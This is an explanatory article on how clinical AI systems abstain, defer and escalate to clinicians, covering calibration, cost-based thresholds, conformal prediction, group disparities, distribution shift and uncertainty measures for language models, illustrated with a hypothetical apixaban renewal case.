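# Clinical AI systems that abstain, escalate to clinicians and can be audited

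## What it means for a clinical AI system to hold back

Clinical AI systems help to diagnose patients, predict what will happen to them, answer their questions or carry out a step of their care. By default, they return an answer for every case, even when the evidence is weak. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that instead decline to predict when an error looks likely, so that a human expert can take the case.

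Four kinds of clinical AI system are relevant here. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as a retinal photograph or a chest X-ray. A risk score turns a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results into a probability, for instance of sepsis. A language-model adviser uses a system trained on text to answer questions in ordinary sentences. An agent takes actions, such as renewing a prescription. A chatbot from the company Doctronic has done this in Utah since January 2026. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

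The effect of holding back depends on the type of system. When a classifier or risk score withholds a label or a number, the radiologist or ward doctor carries on as they would have without it. An adviser that withholds a whole answer because one sentence is doubtful also withholds the sound advice in the rest. When an agent holds back, its task is left undone, so a patient whose prescription it was meant to renew may run out of tablets.

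### Confidence, calibration and error rates

Confidence is the probability that a system attaches to its own output. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021), a review of uncertainty in medical machine learning, treats probabilities close to 0 or 1 as high confidence and probabilities near 0.5 as low. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right.

| Stated probability of pneumonia | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Actual share |
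|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 95% | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The classifier is well calibrated in the first three rows but overconfident in the last, where it predicts a 95% probability of disease and only two in three patients have it.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. If this classifier flags everyone above 50%, it catches 64 of the 100 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 64%, and correctly leaves 864 of the 900 others unflagged, a specificity of 96%. Neither number depends on calibration. A version that output 67% in the last row would be perfectly calibrated and have the same sensitivity and specificity.

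If the system withholds its answer whenever the stated probability lies between 10% and 90%, clinicians receive 140 cases and the system handles the other 860. Its coverage, the share of all cases it handles itself, is therefore 86%. The system would have made 72 errors, or 7.2%, if it had answered every case. It makes 36 errors among the cases it keeps, so its selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 4.2%. This is an improvement, but the system made all 36 remaining errors with high confidence.

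A single probability also does not show how firmly the data support it. Kompa and colleagues retrained a simple model on 1,000 resampled versions of a public heart-disease dataset and compared two patients whose average predicted risks were 55% and 65%. Across the retrained models, the first patient's predicted risk had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points and the second's 15.3. Although the average risks are similar, a clinician would have good reason to gather more information on the second patient before deciding anything.

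### Six behaviours that look alike

A patient who reads "I can't help with that" has no way to know why the system didn't answer. At least six different behaviours can cause a missing answer, and the people who run the system need to respond to them differently.

Abstention means withholding an answer that the system could give but that is too likely to be wrong. A retinal classifier abstains when it returns "no result" for a blurred photograph. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines safety refusal, by contrast, as declining a harmful or disallowed request, even one the model could meet. A chatbot refuses in this sense when it declines to write a sick note for a user who admits that the illness is made up. The classifier could answer if it had a sharper photograph, but no further detail would make the false sick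 note acceptable.

The term "abstention" has no settled definition. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, includes refusing a request because of potential harm. This definition seems too broad for clinical use, because a model could score high on abstention by refusing to write sick notes while still guessing at every dose. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model gives an answer after a disclaimer. In a clinic, that is close to answering, since the patient still receives the answer.

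A system that asks for more information is still handling the case itself. For example, a system that asks for a child's weight before giving a paracetamol dose is meant to answer once it has the weight.

A clinical AI system defers when it passes a decision to a particular person or group, usually because they are likely to decide better. For example, a mammography system might leave an unclear scan to a radiologist. Escalation is the process of sending the deferred case to a clinician, with an urgency level and a handover note. If a user tells a symptom checker about crushing chest pain, the system escalates by sending an on-call nurse an urgent alert with the symptoms and the time they began. A system that only tells the user to see a doctor defers without escalating, because it hasn't sent the case to any doctor.

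The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes both abstention and escalation. If the software cannot match the name on a pill bottle to the patient, it abstains without escalating, and the user gets an apology and a technical-support address. If pharmacy records show a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

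Tasks are excluded from scope before any patient arrives. The Utah agreement rules out controlled substances, however confident the software is about a particular request. This rule doesn't rely on estimates of uncertainty, so it works even when those estimates are bad. But it can't distinguish between requests within an excluded category, and it depends on the list of exclusions being well chosen.

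### A renewal request

A hypothetical case shows how these behaviours compete. A 74-year-old woman who takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), asks an AI service to renew her prescription. She recently started taking ibuprofen, and her last kidney test was fourteen months ago.

Her case is ordinary. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants, COX-2–Selective NSAIDs, and Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* followed 30,240 people in the United Kingdom and Quebec who had an irregular heart rhythm and took a drug from apixaban's class together with a drug from ibuprofen's class. Their mean age was 72. Both of her drugs are on Utah's list of 192 renewable medicines.

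Utah's medical licensing board argued, in a letter reported by News From The States, that every renewal requires a fresh check of dose, side effects, contraindications and new interactions. For this woman, a careful clinician would probably start with the ibuprofen: how much she takes, how often, what for, and whether something else would do. The FDA's official label for apixaban, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists ibuprofen's class among the drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Dubei, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish study of 51,794 people on anticoagulants after a clot in a vein, in which taking a painkiller of this class was associated with about 2.2 times the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding. The estimates were lower for ibuprofen than for naproxen or diclofenac, and an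 observational study cannot determine one person's risk, but it is hardly in doubt that the risk goes up. The clinician would also ask about black stools, unusual bruising and any other medicines.

She is also two months late for a blood test of kidney function, which *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* calls for at least once a year. She may be later still, because European guidance relayed in *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation* shortens the interval to six months for patients who are over 75, frail or already have reduced kidney function. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the Utah pilot leaves out drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, yet apixaban is on the pilot's list of included drugs. Perhaps the drafters meant drugs whose dose is adjusted after each test result, and apixaban's dose is not adjusted that way.

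The test can change the dose. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm and the most common reason for this prescription, the label sets 5 mg twice a day and halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. At 74 she does not meet the age condition, so she would have to meet both of the others. If she weighs 70 kg, raised creatinine alone would not lower her dose under the label, although the *Practical Recommendations* table gives the lower dose for severely reduced kidney function alone. This assumes she has atrial fibrillation. If she is taking the drug after a clot in the leg, the schedule is different and she might have finished her course.

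The clinician would also want to know how many tablets she has left. Apixaban's label carries a boxed warning that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots, and its protection can fade within 12 to 24 hours of the last dose. A service that simply declines the renewal may therefore expose her to a stroke while avoiding contributing to a bleed.

### Missing facts, chance and confident error

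More information can resolve some of the clinician's uncertainty. The patient can describe her ibuprofen use in a minute, and a laboratory can measure her creatinine. But even with a complete record, a perfect model could at best give the probability that she will bleed in the coming year. A system that kept asking questions to reach certainty would only delay her care.

Machine-learning researchers draw a similar line. Kompa and colleagues call noise in the measurements *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data cannot remove, and doubt about the model itself *epistemic* uncertainty. In a clinic, "more data" can mean records from more patients or more facts about one patient. Another million patient records would not show how well this woman's kidneys work, but one blood test would. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that outcomes can appear random merely because a relevant feature is missing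 from the model's inputs. Uncertainty that is irreducible when a program has only age and drug names may disappear once it has a laboratory result. In practice, it matters whether someone can get the missing fact before the decision is due.

A confident error fits neither description. Suppose the woman bought her ibuprofen at a supermarket and the service consults only pharmacy records. It finds a stable patient, a familiar drug and no interactions, assigns the renewal a 98% chance of being appropriate, and sends it. Asking her would have removed the uncertainty, but nothing in the service's inputs indicated a need to ask.

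High-confidence errors are the hardest case for any abstaining system, because low confidence is usually what triggers abstention. A stricter threshold helps little. In the pneumonia table, the threshold would have to rise above 95% to stop the 20 false alarms in the last row, and the system would then also withhold the 40 correct findings in that row. These errors are also hard to discover afterwards, because the cases that reach a clinician are the low-confidence ones.

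Kompa and colleagues hope that a well-calibrated model would report high uncertainty when given a patient unlike those in its training data, such as someone whose organs are mirror-reversed, or data from a hospital whose measurements fall in a different range. The second example is a distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data a system was tested on and those it is now used on. Models do not reliably report high uncertainty in these cases. The review cites a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues in which one popular family of methods gave good uncertainty estimates under such shifts only on simple datasets.

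Catching a confident error therefore requires information that the original confidence score lacks. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one design that puts a separate filter in front of the model to reject cases unlike the training data. This filter would stop the patient with reversed organs but let the apixaban request through, because the training data contain patients like a 74-year-old on apixaban. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compares a system's confidence with the available evidence and, when the confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, requests particular tests or recommends a specialist. That seems closer to what the apixaban case needs, provided the designers counted over-the-counter drugs among the evidence a renewal requires.

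### From the reject option to "I don't know"

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is older than medical AI. In 1957 C. K. Chow published a decision rule for recognising printed characters, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of declining. Hellman studied the same problem that year. Researchers came to call declining to answer the reject option. The early work dealt with ambiguity, where an input could plausibly belong to either of two classes. By the 1980s and 1990s others had added novelty, where the input resembles nothing in the training data. The basic trade-off has not changed, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still presents it as a curve of errors against rejections.

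Interest revived as neural networks spread into high-stakes uses, and by 2020 researchers had methods for training a network to abstain or to defer to an expert. Medicine had mostly not adopted them. A January 2021 review by Kompa and colleagues noted that four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016, which read images for diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, had no way to abstain and no reported calibration. The review urged that medical models be able to say "I don't know", much as a physician with an unusual case asks a colleague for a second opinion. Under its proposal, the clinician could still see the model's output, and an abstention would prompt them to look again. Kompa and colleagues argued that this would earn clinicians' trust, but they did not test it.

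## Setting a threshold for abstention

Most systems that can abstain do so when a confidence score falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with taking up a clinician's time, and Chow's 1970 analysis expresses this comparison as a formula.

### Chow's rule

Kompa and colleagues give a basic loss function for a model that can abstain, in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a fixed loss α between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer whenever 1 − p is less than α, or equivalently, whenever p is above 1 − α. For example, if the loss from an abstention is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

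In medicine, different errors rarely cost the same. Take a hypothetical screening system that can clear a patient, flag a patient for treatment or defer to a clinician. Let one clinician review cost 1, wrongly flagging a healthy patient 2, and wrongly clearing a sick one 200. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected costs are:

- clearing: 200 × p
- flagging: 2 × (1 − p)
- clinician review: 1

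Clearing a patient has a lower expected loss than clinician review only when the probability of disease is below 0.5%, and flagging has a lower expected loss than review only when that probability is above 50%. Every patient in between goes to the clinician. At a 3% probability of disease, the expected loss is 6 for clearing, 1.94 for flagging and 1 for review, so the system should defer even though it estimates a 97% probability that the patient is healthy.

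With these costs, the pneumonia classifier described earlier is nearly useless, because it can't identify any patients who are safe enough to clear. When it deferred everyone between 10% and 90%, 16 of the 800 patients it cleared had pneumonia, and those misses alone would cost 3,200. Chow's rule sends all 800 to a clinician, because their stated probability of pneumonia is 2%, along with the 100 patients at 20%. The system keeps the remaining 100 cases, and the total cost is 972, compared with 1,000 for reviewing all 1,000 patients.

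The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewing clinician is right. A clinician who misses disease raises the expected loss from deferral above 1. Calibration matters most near the lower threshold. If patients with a stated risk of 0.4% really have a risk of 2%, the average loss from clearing each one is 4 instead of the predicted 0.8. Among 500 such patients, 10 would be sick instead of 2, a difference small enough that a developer needs many labelled cases to detect it.

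Someone also has to decide how many clinician reviews are worth doing to prevent one missed diagnosis, for example 200. Many developers avoid this decision by setting a maximum error rate instead. Kompa and colleagues note that an abstention rule from either approach can be converted into a rule for the other.

### Risk and coverage

Suppose a model makes 100 errors when it answers all 1,000 cases in a test set. With a threshold, it answers 600 cases, makes 12 errors and defers the other 400 cases. Its coverage is 60%, and its selective risk falls from 10% to 2%. It would have been wrong on 88 of the deferred cases, or 22%.

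Each possible threshold gives one such pair of numbers, and plotting all the pairs produces the risk-coverage curve. A system that deferred cases at random would have a selective risk of about 10% at every coverage. One that deferred all its errors first would have zero risk up to 90% coverage. This system's curve lies between those two, and its gap from the second means more review work for clinicians. The model was right on 312 of the 400 deferred cases, so clinicians review about four and a half cases for each error they catch.

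The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases. A score that overstates every probability can still have an excellent curve, as long as the cases it ranks lowest are the ones the model gets wrong. Chow's rule also needs the probabilities to be accurate, because it compares them with costs.

Image classifiers often use the probability of the top label as the score, but language models need other signals. Some scores rank cases poorly. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared several methods on medical images. With the top-label probability, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on the remaining images rose as the model deferred more. With Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary, balanced accuracy fell steadily. Models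 trained to defer did well at first, but their deferrals got worse once they had deferred about 15% of cases in one design and 40% in another.

### Testing a threshold on labelled cases

An error rate of 2% on 600 cases is only an estimate, and it is likely to be too low if a developer chose the threshold because it looked good on those same cases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a statistical test, an approach that works for any model.

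The developer sets aside labelled cases that the model has never seen, then chooses a limit on selective risk, say 4%, and a tolerated chance of wrongly concluding that a threshold meets it, say 5%. For each candidate threshold, the developer starts by assuming that the true error rate is above the limit, then uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly 4%. If that probability is small enough, the developer can reject the assumption and use the threshold.

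| Cases answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 600 | 12 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 21 | 3% | 10% |

If the true error rate were 4%, 600 answers would contain 24 errors on average, and 12 or fewer only 0.47% of the time. The middle threshold therefore passes easily if it is the only one tested. The same 12 errors would not support a limit of 3%, because a system with a 3% error rate would make 12 or fewer errors 8.8% of the time.

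Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. With twenty independent tests of thresholds that were all slightly too lax, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of thresholds tested. The middle row, at 0.47%, just passes with ten thresholds, where the limit is 0.5%, but fails with twenty, where the limit is 0.25%.

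Angelopoulos and colleagues found that another method, fixed-sequence testing, gave much better results. The developer decides the order of the thresholds in advance, usually starting with the strictest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the table, the first two rows pass and the third fails, so the system goes into use answering about 60% of cases. The third threshold had an observed error rate below the limit, but 700 cases were too few to show that the true rate was also below it.

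An unusually favourable labelled sample can lead the method to choose a threshold whose true selective risk is above 4%, but the chance of this is at most 5%. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

Selective risk counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so a hospital worried about misses would run the test on cleared patients alone. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of cleared patients are sick, a system would have to clear 598 labelled patients without a miss. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that sample size also limited the accuracy that could be guaranteed for classifiers of skin lesions and tissue slides. Past a certain point, rejecting more images lowered the guaranteed accuracy, because too few images were left to estimate it from.

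### Prediction sets

With conformal prediction, the system instead returns a set of labels that should contain the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a few hundred labelled cases.

Suppose the developer of a skin-lesion classifier has 500 labelled cases and wants the classifier to give sets of labels that include the correct one 90% of the time. The developer scores each case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so higher scores mean worse mistakes. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 451st smallest (451 is 90% of 501, rounded up). If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a lesion 55% for melanoma,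 30% for a harmless mole and 10% for a keratosis, the set is "melanoma or mole".

This works because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking with the 500 old ones. It has a just over 90% chance of being among the lowest 451 of the 501, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label. The sets are valid however bad the model is, but a useless model's sets will be too large to act on.

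Conformal prediction researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer. "Capture rate" is a clearer name, because "coverage" can be mistaken for the share of cases a system handles itself.

In a task with two labels, a set can hold either label, both or neither. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* treats a single label as an answer and a pair as an abstention when distinguishing two subtypes of lung cancer. Mehrtens and colleagues argue convincingly that using only the single-label sets to raise accuracy is a mistake. By their arithmetic, a 90% capture rate among 100 patients is compatible with 80 correct single labels, 10 wrong single labels and 10 pairs, but also with 90 pairs and 10 wrong single labels. A system that answered only when it had a single label would be right 89% of the time in the first case and never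 in the second. In practice, single-label predictions are usually more accurate than the rest, but the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure this.

### Guarantees for both groups of patients

Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik designed StratCP for this problem and describe it in *Act or Defer* (Zitnik Lab, 2026). The method is added to an existing model and provides one guarantee for the patients it selects for action and another for those it defers.

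StratCP compares each patient's confidence score with the scores of expert-labelled cases and calculates how surprising such a high score would be if the proposed call were wrong. It selects as many patients as it can while keeping the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among those selected, below a chosen limit such as 5%. The remaining patients are harder than average, so a conformal threshold from the whole population would not suit them. StratCP therefore applies the same selection rule to the labelled cases and builds prediction sets using only those it would have deferred. For each deferred patient, the clinician gets a short list of diagnoses, which should contain the right one for, say, 95% of deferred patients.

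One test used brain-tumour slides to identify tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene. With an error limit of 5%, StratCP's calls were wrong 4.6% of the time, against 9.6% for the calls selected by standard conformal prediction. In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients, 119.2 on average against 97.5.

The false discovery rate is an average over repeated use, so the proportion of errors in a particular batch of patients can exceed it. The choice of 5% also needs justification. Under the losses assumed in the screening example, a system that was wrong about 5% of the patients it cleared would incur an average loss of 10 per cleared patient, compared with 1 for a review.

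### Which cases the system keeps

A risk-coverage curve can look good even when the system still makes the errors that matter most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks to recognise abnormal images of the digestive tract and averaged their outputs. In a severe stress test, the networks learned from 837 images of one resolution and then classified 5,909 images of other resolutions. Accuracy was 0.683 when the system classified every image and 0.852 when it classified only the quarter it was most confident about.

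Sensitivity among those confident cases was only 0.611, so the system called 39% of the abnormal images normal. (At full coverage the paper gives sensitivity as 0.417 in one place and 0.461 in another.) Most of the gain in accuracy came from specificity, which reached 0.985. An accuracy of 0.852 with this sensitivity and specificity implies that about 36% of the retained images were abnormal, and that roughly 18% of the images the system confidently cleared showed disease. That rate is too high for a screening programme, and it casts doubt on the conclusion by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases". The training set was small, so a better-trained system would probably do better.

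In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) looked at which cases abstention removes. They trained three kinds of model to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients and tested them on scans from other hospitals, including a set of 118. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). On the 118 scans, the convolutional model averaged 0.366 and missed the tumour completely in 28.8%. After deferring the 30% of scans it was least confident about, it averaged 0.516 on the rest and missed the tumour completely in 7.2% of them. After deferring the least confident half, it had no complete misses.

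The 35 deferred scans had a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for the retained scans. Tumours smaller than 5 mL made up only 1.9% of the model's training cases but 31.4% of the test cases. Deferral sent the model's failures to a radiologist, as intended, but did not make the model better at finding small tumours.

In 22 of the study's 35 deferred cases, the model had outlined nothing, and the researchers gave these scans a confidence of zero, so they were deferred first. Every scan in the test contained a tumour, so a blank output was always an error. But in a hospital where many livers are healthy, the same rule would defer every scan that the model correctly left blank.

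### Gaps between groups of patients

Abstention can also help some patients more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may be undiagnosed.

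On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the worst-served group benefited much less. Its accuracy fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs, and on the X-rays it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered dropped to half, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

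A made-up example shows how abstaining can lower accuracy. Suppose that, of 100 patients with fluid and no tube, the model confidently misses 40, confidently detects 20, and has low confidence on the other 40, of whom it gets 25 right. Abstaining on the 40 low-confidence cases lowers its accuracy from 45% to 33% (20 of the remaining 60). Accuracy falls because most of the errors in this group are confident, so abstention removes more correct answers than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, a group that starts below 50% accuracy always gets worse as the threshold rises.

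They partly remedied this by training the model to minimise its loss on the group where it performed worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on the X-rays. This method requires someone to label the groups in advance, but a hospital may not know that chest tubes are the problem.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found a similar effect in models that predict a number instead of a label. On an insurance dataset, lower coverage reduced the error for women, who were the majority, and increased it for men. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that this happens because uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data. Even if its accuracy is equal across groups, a system that abstains on uncertain cases will therefore refer a larger share of patients from those groups to clinicians, and those patients may wait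 longer as a result. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a model should settle doubtful cases in a small group by drawing on the larger groups its members also belong to, and should abstain only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

The right fix depends on where the gap arises. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 133 imaging models and found that, within a hospital, error rates at a shared decision threshold differed significantly between race groups, but how well the models ranked images did not. A developer can address that kind of gap by examining the threshold for each group before retraining the model. But a new threshold would not catch many of the model's errors on patients without chest tubes, because the model is often confident when it is wrong about them.

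### Averages and distribution shift

Statistical guarantees of this kind are averages over patients like those in the labelled sample. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical population that is 95% white and 5% black. If prediction sets contained the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, the overall rate would still be above 90%. In their experiment with seven skin conditions, the sets met the target overall and exceeded it for common moles, but fell short for melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports similar shortfalls for several patient groups in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records.

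A guarantee for each patient would be better, but Kompa and colleagues explain that no method can provide one in general without assumptions about the data. They compare an average guarantee to the average survival rate for a cancer, and an individual guarantee to a prediction for one person. Developers can calibrate separately for each group, but each group then needs its own labelled cases, and there may not be enough for rare diseases.

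The guarantees also assume that new patients come from the same population as the labelled ones. Suppose a system's error rate is 1% on straightforward patients and 8% on complicated ones. In a clinic where 10% of answered cases are complicated, its selective risk is 1.7%, below a limit of 4%. In a hospital where half of answered cases are complicated, the same model and threshold give a selective risk of 4.5%, which exceeds the limit. The original test was sound, but its guarantee does not apply to the hospital's patient population.

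A change in how common a disease is can have the same effect, even if the images look the same as before. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested prediction sets on tissue slides, the sets no longer met the guaranteed capture rate on slides from two new medical centres, or when the proportions of the labels changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new centres restored it.

If the developer knows how the mix of patients has changed, an easier correction is to reweight the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a scan-reading model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 95% of patients are adults. Giving the adult cases more weight restores the guarantee if the relation between scan and disease is the same at both sites. Recalibration also has limits. In the endoscopy study, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy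 from 0.172 to 0.036, but the system was no better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

A shift can also change how much work reaches clinicians. Kutlu and colleagues chose confidence thresholds on a set of 15 patients and applied them unchanged to the 118 scans. The transformer model kept only 40.7% of cases at a threshold meant to keep 70%, so a radiology department would have received about twice as many deferrals as it had planned for. For the other two models, coverage was 8 to 13 percentage points above the target. A hospital can see a change in coverage within days, because counting deferrals takes no labels, but a rise in selective risk can go unnoticed for much longer, since someone has to check the cases the system kept.

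## Measuring a language model's uncertainty

Unlike an image classifier's label, a language model's advice doesn't come with a probability that it is correct. Researchers have instead built uncertainty scores from the probabilities of the words, the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers, or the activity inside the network.

The usual measure of a confidence score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a ranking no better than chance has 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

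### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this number shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 12-token answer has a probability of 28% and a 24-token answer has a probability of 8%. So researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

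The average still measures how predictable the wording is. "Renew apixaban 5 mg twice a day" and "continue her current dose" are the same advice, and a model that always gives this advice may split its probability between the two phrasings. A long explanation of a wrong answer can consist mostly of stock phrases with high probabilities. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this score on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams. The score's AUROC was 0.205 with the open model Llama-3.1-8B, so the model's wrong answers usually had higher probabilities than its right ones.

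The wording problem does not arise when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Each letter's probability then works like the probability an image classifier assigns to a class, provided the model's developer makes the letter probabilities available.

### Stated confidence

Another method is to ask the model how sure it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and takes one extra question. A variant called P(True) involves giving the model its own proposed answer and asking whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

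Both numbers come from the same network that produced the answer, so a single error in the network can produce both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes models that gave fluent recommendations for patients whose context was absent from the training data, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case. Lange gives no error rates, but the observation fits the weak results for stated confidence in Wang and colleagues' tests (see the table below).

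### Agreement and semantic entropy

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model answers a multiple-choice question eight times and picks B every time, B is more likely to be right than if its answers had varied. Agreement is harder to measure with free text, because a program must first identify which answers mean the same thing.

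Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures a language model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group only if a second model judges that each implies the other. The simplest version then computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. H is zero when all the answers have the same meaning.

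Suppose a service asks a language model eight times whether to renew apixaban for the 74-year-old woman described earlier, and that the model knows about the ibuprofen and the overdue kidney test. The eight answers, made up for this example, fall into four groups:

| Advice | Samples | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew at 5 mg twice a day and stop the ibuprofen | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for a kidney test before renewing | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
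| Renew at 2.5 mg twice a day | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Renew at 5 mg twice a day | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits. A program that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning would report 3 bits, the maximum for eight samples. With an abstention threshold of 1 bit, the service would pass this request to a clinician.

The result depends on how strictly the program groups the answers. Advice to renew the prescription and stop the ibuprofen implies advice to renew, but not the other way round, so the last row forms its own group. A developer who compared only the renewal and dose would merge it with the first row, and the entropy would fall to 1.30 bits. Entropy also does not depend on what the disagreement is about. A split of seven to one gives 0.54 bits whether the one differing answer proposes a different pack size or proposes stopping the anticoagulant.

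Semantic entropy also misses the confident error about supermarket ibuprofen described earlier. The model might recommend renewing at 5 mg in all eight answers, which would give an entropy of zero. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because they would be missing the same fact.

On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy reduces to the entropy of the answer letters the model chooses. Wang and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the other signals on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The questions came from MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam benchmark.

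| Signal | AUROC on MedQA | AUROC on MMLU-Pro medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.400 | 0.474 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.585 | 0.651 |
| P(True) | 0.602 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.677 | 0.698 |
| Entropy of eight answers | 0.681 | 0.703 |

Signals based on several sampled answers performed best here, but even the top one would misrank roughly a third of pairs. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise found that semantic entropy did well on clinical questions and that most signals taken from a single answer did not. Sampling requires the model to answer every question several times.

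### Classifiers on internal activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a token. A developer can record the activations for questions with known answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead. This training requires no answer key, and the finished probe needs only one answer per question.

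Probes take little compute to run, and they can use information that doesn't appear in the model's text. But a hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet normally has no access to the activations a probe reads. A probe is also trained on a particular set of questions, so its scores may become much less informative when the patients or topics change. Wang and colleagues did not include a probe in their comparison, so the table doesn't show whether one would have beaten sampling.

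### When every sample agrees

Qwen3-8B gave the same answer eight times out of eight on 746 MedQA questions, 59% of the benchmark, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13%) were wrong. A signal based on votes can't distinguish the wrong answers from the correct ones, because all 746 questions have the same score. On MedXpertQA, a set of harder, expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

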